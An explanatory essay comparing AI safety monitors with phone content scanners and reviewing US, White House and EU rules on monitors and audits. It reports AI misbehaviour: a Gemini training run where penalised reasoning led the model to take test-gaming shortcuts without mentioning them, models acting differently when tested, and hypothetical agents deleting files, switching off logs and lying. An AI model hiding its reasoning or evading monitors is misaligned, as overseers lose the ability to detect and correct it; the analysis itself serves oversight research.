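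Developers and users may also disagree about what a false positive is. In its account of the Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic defined false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". It said Fable 5.1 had fewer of them than Fable 5 had at launch, but that its classifiers would still block some benign uses out of caution. A student whose innocent question about toxins was blocked would call that a mistake, but under Anthropic's definition it is a false positive only if the company did not mean to block questions of that kind. A company could therefore lower its false positive rate by widening the category it intends to block.

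Outsiders can at least measure the blocks that users see. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent test, sent the model harmless multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and counted how many its classifier blocked. People outside a messaging company could not easily do the same with a scanner that sends its reports in secret. But the test comes with the warning that Anthropic can adjust the classifier at any time without changing the model, so the results describe only the day of the test.

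Users can't see the results of self-assessment, so the public depends on Anthropic's own figures. On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, with a false positive rate of 1%. How many of the flags sent to reviewers would be false alarms depends on the base rate of harmful conversations, which Anthropic did not give with these figures. The table applies the usual precision formula to a million conversations, assuming that the stronger classifier is always right.

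| Share of conversations that are harmful | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 7,800 | 9,900 | 44% |
| One in 1,000 | 780 | about 10,000 | 7% |
| One in 10,000 | 78 | about 10,000 | 0.8% |

A false positive rate of 1% is much less serious here than it would be if every flag led to a ban, because each flag comes with a priority score and reviewers can start with the most urgent conversations. Self-assessment caught 94% of the conversations that the stronger classifier rated high-priority.

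But the stronger classifier is not always right. Some of the flags it judged wrong may have been correct, and both systems may have missed other harmful conversations. Agreement between two AI systems is weaker evidence than agreement with experts who have investigated what the users were doing.

### When should a company call the police?

OpenAI's policy is to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The criteria are flexible, because someone planning an attack may never tell a chatbot the target, the means and the time.

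The best-known case involves a threat that OpenAI detected but did not report. Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user described scenarios of gun violence. An automated system flagged the account, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to The Decoder, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Management decided against it, and the company banned the account. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports police allegations that the user, by then 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

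OpenAI told a Canadian minister in a letter that it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025. The detector had worked, and people had reviewed its flag. The outcome depended on the company's threshold for calling the police.

The monitors later missed a second account that the user had opened. OpenAI discovered it only after the police named the suspect, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. OpenAI promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban. It also changed its thresholds, and Ann O'Leary, one of its vice presidents, said that under the new rules it would have referred the first account to the police.

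Lowering the threshold for referrals can send police to more harmless people. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's criticism of OpenAI, reports that the company had defended itself by raising the concern that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. The arithmetic supports that concern, though it can sound trivial after eight deaths. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 100 of them are planning an attack. If the company refers 90 of those to the police, along with one in every 100,000 of the others, officers will visit about 1,000 harmless people to find the 90.

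The public would need to know how many accounts like this one belonged to people who never hurt anyone to judge whether the old threshold was reasonable. OpenAI's description of its policy gives no numbers for flags, referrals or successful appeals. Content scanning has better public data on this. Germany, for example, publishes how many of the reports it receives describe a crime.

### How monitors check AI agents

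An agent that is supposed to repair a program might delete files it had no permission to touch, or copy data to the wrong place. Monitors look for such behaviour in the record of what the agent did and in its written reasoning, the text in which many models work through a problem before acting. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out a system with four automated layers, followed by a human response:

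1. Activation probes check the numbers inside the model as it works. A probe is usually a small, cheap classifier.
2. An AI model acts as a reviewer.
3. An investigative agent looks into the case.
4. A further automated investigation follows.

The company wants responders to be able to step in before an incident gets worse. It now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which it released in 2026.

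Anthropic also monitors its own staff's use of its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action before it happens. Later review may be enough if someone can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it is little help after an AI agent has sent confidential data to a stranger.

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures on an earlier version of its monitoring system, which had checked tens of millions of records of coding agents at work over five months. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that about 1,000 of these records raised moderate-severity alerts, which required human review, and none raised an alert at the highest level. Many of the 1,000 came from deliberate tests.

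That is fewer than one moderate alert in 10,000 records, so reviewers could probably have read every alert. A monitor with a 1% false positive rate would have produced at least 200,000 flags from 20 million records. But the low number doesn't show how much the monitor missed.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that three weeks of outside testing found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, some of which the company has since addressed.

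### Five points of comparison with scanners on phones

| | Scanner on a phone | Monitor of AI users | Monitor of a company's own agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | On the user's device | Usually on the developer's servers | On the developer's servers |
| Base rate | Very low: Microsoft's server scanning found about 2.7 illegal items per million | Not published; depends on how broadly the developer defines misuse | Low: fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 records at OpenAI |
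| Correct answers | Good for listed images, poor for new ones | Often depend on the user's intentions | Available for staged and recorded incidents, not for unforeseen ones |
| Who reviews flags | Company staff, then a clearing house or the police | Software alone for rerouting; company staff for serious cases | Software, then company staff |
| Adding a target | New list entries or a retrained classifier, sent to every phone | A new classifier or instruction on the server | A new classifier or instruction on the server |

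As with content scanning, running the monitor on a server prevents attackers from copying it and experimenting in private. Anthropic also keeps traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to recognise attacks spread over many requests. Before Fable 5 launched, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model respond as if it had no safeguards, and found none. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them widely.

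A developer that offers its model for download gives up this advantage. A monitor supplied with the model would be on hardware the user controls, and the user could study it and decide whether to run it. The developer would be in a weaker position than Apple, which controls the iPhone's operating system. A cloud company that hosts a downloadable model can still run a monitor on its own servers, but that covers only people who choose to use its service.

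#### How quickly can the targets change?

The same servers make it easy to add targets. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 after an export control order from the US government. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model was back by 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique that prompted the order in more than 99% of cases. A company that had to update a scanner on every phone would have struggled to act as quickly.

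Some monitors are even easier to extend to new targets. A language model can follow written instructions, so an operator may be able to add a target by writing a sentence, without listing images or collecting training examples. The sentence can describe an idea, such as plans for a protest, and the model can look for it however people phrase it.

Anthropic has already expanded and narrowed what its monitors target. On earlier models, it blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, it extended the blocks to most of biology and chemistry because it feared that well-resourced attackers could use the more capable model for dangerous research. It narrowed them two months later. Users could see these changes because they received notices, and many had reason to complain. They would be much less likely to notice a new target if a monitor flagged conversations silently.

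The block on distillation also shows how a safety system can serve a company's other interests. Anthropic reasonably argues that a rival could release a copied model without safeguards, but blocking distillation also protects Anthropic's business. Critics of phone scanning predicted that copyright owners would ask for scanning to protect their business interests too. AI developers can add such protection to their own systems without a court order.

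#### Who knows the right answer?

Analysts can confirm that a listed image shows child abuse, but even an expert who reads a whole conversation may not be able to tell whether someone asking about a software vulnerability wants to fix it or exploit it. The question can be worded identically in both cases. Google's reviewers faced the same difficulty with the San Francisco father's medical photos.

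AI developers can partly avoid the problem by checking the person instead of the request. Anthropic lifts some safeguards for approved security organisations and biology researchers, and Google also has a trusted access programme. This approach would do little for content scanning, since almost nobody can lawfully possess abuse images. It also favours people at organisations the developer has heard of over independent researchers and students.

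Agent monitors are in one respect easier to test than abuse scanners, because a developer can stage misbehaviour without handling illegal material. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. It also audits its current internal traffic, which a messaging company could hardly do with private messages.

Staged incidents can't cover failures that nobody has thought of. Sheahan's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026) argues that some of these will appear only in real-world use. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. Vera Wilde's objection to scanning for new abuse images therefore applies here too.

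Sheahan's remedy is to have AI models analyse how users respond, since a user who protests that the model has done something wrong provides a kind of correct answer. This finds failures without anyone having to predict them, but only if the user notices. A user may thank an agent that quietly does something wrong and reports success. Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its risk assessment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses the shortcomings of tests, monitoring and stress-testing, all of which the company uses.

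#### Who checks the company?

NCMEC and the police see a company's reports of child abuse, so outsiders can notice some of its mistakes. When an AI monitor flags one of the developer's own agents, the developer's staff decide whether the flag was right, how serious the incident was and whether to tell anyone else, and answering honestly may delay a product.

OpenAI has started to publish some of these cases. In September 2026 it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which describes a voluntary process for investigating and disclosing them, together with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Outsiders can learn from the reports, but OpenAI chooses which incidents qualify. Outsiders also can't calculate an error rate from six cases without knowing how many flags the staff dismissed, and why.

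### What happens when training penalises the evidence?

Phone scanners can change people's behaviour, for example by driving offenders to another app, but a scanner's operator has no direct control over how people respond. An AI developer shapes its agents' behaviour through training, and that training can accidentally make a monitor less reliable.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grading system scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose the task is to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests. The model might repair it properly, or it might just write the expected results into the program. If it writes out its plan first, a monitor can read the plan and flag the shortcut.

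Now suppose the grading system takes off points whenever the written reasoning mentions a shortcut. An attempt can avoid the penalty by doing the work properly or by taking the shortcut without mentioning it, so training can make either behavior more common.

Something similar happened at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one training run, Google accidentally penalised shortcuts in the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts in the reasoning would have concluded that the model had become much more honest. Google gave the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

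This was a single run, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models or other kinds of misbehaviour. The model's reasoning became less reliable because it was used in the grading, and the run doesn't show that reading the reasoning has the same effect. A developer can still penalise the shortcut itself if it can detect the shortcut from the agent's actions. Google must have had some way to do this, because it counted shortcuts that the model left out of its reasoning.

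Keeping the monitor out of the grading may not be enough. Suppose a developer sees many alerts, adjusts the training, sees fewer alerts and releases the model. Some of those adjustments may have removed only the signs of bad behaviour. Police face the same doubt when reports of abuse from a messaging app decline, because offenders may have stopped or learned to avoid the scanner. The AI developer has better ways to find out, since it can run the old and new models on the same tasks and compare what they do.

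Written reasoning can also become less useful without such a grading mistake. OpenAI's own tests found "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, compared with that of earlier models, according to the safety document that Gizmodo quoted. OpenAI said it would deploy the model with additional monitoring of its reasoning. A developer that measured a monitor's accuracy on last year's agents would have to measure it again on this year's, even if the monitor hadn't changed. Britain's accreditation scheme has to deal with changes to the scanner, but it doesn't have this problem, because photos aren't replaced by new versions that are harder to scan.

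Developers can also help their monitors by trying to train agents to describe their work openly and leave safeguards alone, which governments cannot do with phone owners. In Google's tests, Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring even in situations designed to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Such results are encouraging to the extent that the tests resemble real work.

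### Where the comparison fails

The case against phone scanning rests largely on privacy, and that argument is weaker against AI monitors. Chatbot users send their words to the company for its model to process, while WhatsApp users send theirs to a friend through a company that has promised not to read them.

Chatbot users still have privacy to lose. Many discuss their health, marriages or employers' secrets, and they may accept that software processes a conversation without expecting an employee to read it. Monitoring can also lead a company to keep more data. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic, including business customers' traffic, for Fable 5 and models of similar or greater capability. It promised not to use the data for training or any purpose unrelated to safety, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. These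 protections are sensible, but a company can change its policy more easily than a parliament can amend a law.

A company's own agents have a much weaker claim to privacy than a person does. The company owns the computers, assigns the work and may record every step, as it could with any other software. It can check all of an agent's runs without needing grounds for suspicion, so the European dispute over whether to search everyone or only suspects has no real equivalent. Monitoring can still affect people's privacy, because an agent's records may contain messages from employees or files from customers. If the agent works for an outside business, that business may not want the developer's staff to read those records.

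Mistakes also have different consequences. A false alarm about an agent may waste a reviewer's time or interrupt a useful task, but nobody loses ten years of family photos or gets questioned by the police. A company can therefore set a much lower threshold for flagging its agents than would be tolerable for its users, as long as reviewers can still read the flags carefully. A missed alarm may matter more, because an agent can take thousands of actions before anyone looks.

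Phone scanners check the content of millions of people who mostly act separately. A company's agents may all be copies of one model, so a single fault can appear in thousands of runs at the same time. If the monitor detects the fault, the developer may be able to correct it in every copy at once, which has no parallel in policing. But checking more runs may not help if the monitor misses the fault, because it may miss it every time.

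## What do AI laws require of monitors and those who audit them?

None of the main AI safety laws in the United States and the European Union sets a maximum error rate for a monitor. American state laws mostly require developers to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and then to do what they published. Illinois will also require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The White House's voluntary accord calls for outside audits sooner but doesn't set rules for how to carry them out.

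| Text | Must developers run monitors? | Error rate | Who may audit | Access to the running system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Not directly | None | No audit | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Not directly | None, but a regulator can ask for more information | No audit | None |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Not directly | None | A competent firm with no financial interest in the developer | To necessary "materials" |
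| White House Accord, September 2026 | Yes, but voluntary | None | An independent auditor or evaluator, not defined further | Not specified |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Yes, after release, for companies that sign | None | Qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | Yes, to the model |

### State laws that enforce a developer's own promises

The three state laws cover frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A model trained with fewer operations is outside these laws, however capable it is, and so are its monitors. The laws place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

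California's SB 53 came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, after vetoing a broader bill the year before. An analysis for the California State Assembly called its approach "very light-touch" because it relied on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable. New York then amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois reused much of the same wording.

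Each law requires large developers to publish a framework, a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The requirement closest to monitoring covers the models a developer uses internally. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the Assembly's version of amendments that the governor signed as a Senate bill, requires developers to describe in detail how they handle the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires them only to describe how they approach it. Neither text specifies a kind of monitor or how much it must catch.

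Developers must follow their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer promises to "monitor internal agents for sabotage" and another promises to catch 90% of staged sabotage attempts. If both companies' monitors catch 80%, only the second company has broken its promise. The maximum fines in New York and Illinois are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, or 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. Bad publicity may cost a company more than the fine, but a vaguer promise also makes bad publicity less likely.

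A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. It could use that power to ask developers how often their monitors err, without needing a new law.

### Do incident reports reveal a failing monitor?

All three states require developers to report critical safety incidents. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, but developers must also report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert their controls or monitoring, even if no one has been hurt. They don't have to report it if the model did so in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

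Pozza, Scott and White point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for a report, while California allows 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, New York and Illinois require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The rule on deception is narrow because it covers only deception that also shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. These laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If an agent switched off a log to finish a task sooner and then lied about it, the developer might reasonably decide that it didn't have to report this.

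A poor monitor also produces fewer reports. In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Suppose the AI agents at each of two companies make ten serious attempts to evade oversight. One company's monitor catches nine and the other's catches one. The first company files nine reports and looks more dangerous, although its monitoring is much better. The second files one report and has missed no deadline, because it doesn't know about the other nine attempts.

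Outsiders would have trouble making this comparison. New York and Illinois both exempt incident reports from their freedom-of-information laws. Their annual public summaries, due to start in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, will contain only anonymised totals.

### What will the Illinois auditors check?

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a significant change from self-reported compliance and compares it with audit rules for online content, such as those in the EU's Digital Services Act.

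The law sets several conditions for the auditor:

- The firm must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- Neither the firm nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may not make the fee depend on the result.
- The firm must follow generally accepted auditing standards and disclose how it manages conflicts of interest.

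There may be few firms qualified to do the audits at first. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argued that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the law, so they presumably expect someone to be able to do the work by 2028.

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and can forbid notes and copies. The law doesn't specify whether materials include the monitor itself. An auditor who wanted to test the monitor with staged misbehaviour could point out that the report must contain a detailed assessment of internal controls. The developer could reply that an audit of compliance needs only documents and records. The first audits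 are more than a year away, so nobody has had to settle this question yet.

The auditor's main task is to determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own framework. If the developer promises in its framework that a monitor will check every internal agent, and the records show that the monitor did, the auditor can report compliance even if the monitor misses half of what it is supposed to catch.

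The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Readers should therefore learn at least the auditor's method, unless the developer redacts it.

Employees may know things that an auditor can't find in the files. The Illinois General Assembly protected staff who manage critical safety risks if they report violations or serious dangers to state authorities. Large developers must also let these staff raise concerns anonymously inside the company and update them every month on any investigation. An engineer who knows that a monitor has a blind spot could report it to the state or within the company.

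### The White House Accord and its deadlines

President Trump and executives from SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment.
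2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports and oversees the repairs.

The Accord addresses monitors more directly than any of the state laws. Its standard is whether the controls work, whereas a company in Illinois could pass its audit by showing that it followed its own framework. But the Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

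*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene its board committee. The companies have no deadline for completing the audits. Because the January standards are internal, each company can decide what its monitors have to achieve.

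Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the Accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The objection is sound, although Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and stricter rules could bring it business. A company could keep its promise under the Accord by hiring a firm that helped design its controls and letting that firm read the manuals for a week, or by giving outsiders with no ties to it a month to attack its monitors.

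A developer can't use the Accord to avoid the Illinois audits. Illinois accepts compliance with federal rules in place of its own law only if those rules require substantially equivalent independent audits, and the Accord is a voluntary pledge with no binding requirements.

### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to keep monitoring a model's risks after release.

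These developers also agree to let independent evaluators test the model. They can skip this if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if they have looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. Evaluators must have relevant expertise and protect confidential information, and developers must give them enough access to do the job.

This is closer to hands-on testing than anything in the American laws. The Commission can also evaluate a model, either itself or through experts it appoints, and can demand access to the model or its source code. But these tests mainly concern the model's dangers. The code calls for safeguards that withstand attack, but it doesn't set the share of misuse a monitor must catch or the share of harmless requests it may block.

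### A location check for AI chips

The closest hardware parallel to a phone scanner is a proposed location check for AI chips. American export rules restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and smugglers get around them by shipping chips through other countries. The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips. Sellers would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been diverted.

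One method depends on how fast signals travel. A trusted server sends a request that only that chip can answer correctly, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. The round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because a congested network also delays replies from chips that are where they should be, and officials who treated every slow reply as smuggling would accuse honest owners.

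Supporters argue that inspectors can't visit every data centre, and that a chip's location reveals far less than a private message. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, has opposed built-in controls. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that they would give hackers and hostile states a weakness to exploit. Chinese officials had summoned the company days earlier over alleged tracking features, so it also had sales to protect. Nvidia later developed optional location software for its customers, which weakens any claim that such checks are impractical.

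As introduced, the bill would also have officials study what other security mechanisms chips should carry. A mechanism that reports a chip's location could later report what the chip is doing, a kind of expansion that critics of phone scanning would recognise.

### How the AI rules compare with Britain's scanning standards

Britain's accuracy standards for scanners, which grade evidence and set pass marks, are more detailed than any of the AI laws, but they have several of the same gaps.

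| | UK scanning standards | US state laws | White House Accord | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit on errors | None, but developers must measure false positives | None | None | None |
| Independent testing | Optional, and can earn better grades | Not required; Illinois requires an audit | Outside assessment, method undefined | Required for models, with exceptions |
| New approval after updates | Undecided | No approval; yearly audit in Illinois | No approval | No approval; companies update their risk assessments |
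| Assessment in the real setting | Later, before an order; compatibility tests optional | Not explicitly required | Controls in training and deployment | Monitoring after release |
| Limits on what the detector may look for | Child abuse and terrorism content | None | None | None |
| Redress for people wrongly flagged | Complaints to the company, under the wider Act | None | None | None |

None of the texts sets a numerical limit. Unlike Britain's, the AI texts don't even require a developer to measure how often its monitor flags harmless behaviour. They were written with catastrophes in mind. An incident report may reveal harm that a monitor failed to prevent, but no report counts the biologists it wrongly blocked or the customers it wrongly got banned.

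Updates are a larger problem for AI monitors than for scanners. Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifiers at least twice within three months of the model's launch, so an auditor who visited once a year would have seen only one version in operation. The Illinois General Assembly's rules require a new public report for a substantially modified model and a published explanation for a material change to the framework, but they might require neither for a change to a separate classifier.

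The AI laws also do less to limit what monitors can look for. Britain's Online Safety Act names the content that Ofcom can order a company to find. The AI laws name risks that developers must manage, but don't stop them from using the same monitors for anything else, including commercial or political targets. Privacy or consumer law might restrict such uses.

The state laws don't help people whom a monitor wrongly flags. In Illinois, only the attorney general can sue over a violation, and the fines go to the state. The Illinois law leaves people's rights under other laws intact, so a customer could still try to sue for breach of contract, for example. OpenAI lets banned users appeal, but the state laws don't require it to.

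### Are documents enough?

Ofcom made the fullest case for relying on documents when it defended its scanning standards. It argued that detection products are too varied for one numerical limit, and that compulsory tests might deter developers from applying. AI monitors vary even more. More false alarms are acceptable from a classifier that diverts a question to a weaker model than from one that gets a customer reported to the police, so a single limit for both would make little sense.

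AI changes quickly, which is another reason to keep the law flexible. A test for chatbot filters written into law in 2023 might be useless for agents that work unsupervised for hours. The Illinois General Assembly avoided this problem by referring to generally accepted standards and best practices, which auditors can revise without a new law. The drawback is that standards for testing monitors must be developed and generally accepted before auditors can apply them.

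Cost and secrecy are less convincing reasons to avoid tests of the largest developers. Testing would have added at most about £7.5 million to the set-up cost of Britain's whole scheme, which is little for companies with revenues above $500 million. Illinois exempts smaller firms from its audits, which addresses Desai's warning that expensive audits could exclude them. To preserve secrecy, the auditor could leave a monitor's weaknesses out of the published report and test the monitor on the developer's premises, under the same security rules that Illinois allows for reading documents.

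The best evidence for hands-on testing comes from Rein and Kaufman's tests, which revealed gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. A careful reader of the company's documents might have noticed that a monitor didn't cover certain activity, but only testing could show whether an agent could get past a running monitor.

Such a test can also measure the monitor's detection rate, which the laws leave out. Suppose an auditor stages 100 acts of sabotage and the monitor catches 90. Its detection rate for that kind of sabotage is about 90%, give or take six percentage points. Even if it catches all 100, it could be missing up to about 3% of such acts. The auditor can also measure false alarms by having people review a sample of ordinary work that the monitor flagged and a sample that it passed.

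A test result also goes out of date when the monitor or the model changes. Desai pointed to a new joint service from the AICPA, the professional association of American accountants, and AIUC, a private company that certifies AI agents. The service combines a conventional audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Quarterly tests would miss a change that a developer made and reversed within a few weeks, but they would catch far more than the yearly audit in Illinois.

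Testing can't fully replace the documents. An auditor who measures a 90% detection rate still has to find out whether anyone reads the alerts, who can switch the monitor off, and what happened the last time it caught something. Desai therefore wants audits to combine technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, with assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls. The Illinois law requires experience with the first group and adherence to the second group's standards, but leaves the auditor and the developer to negotiate whether anyone tests the monitor.
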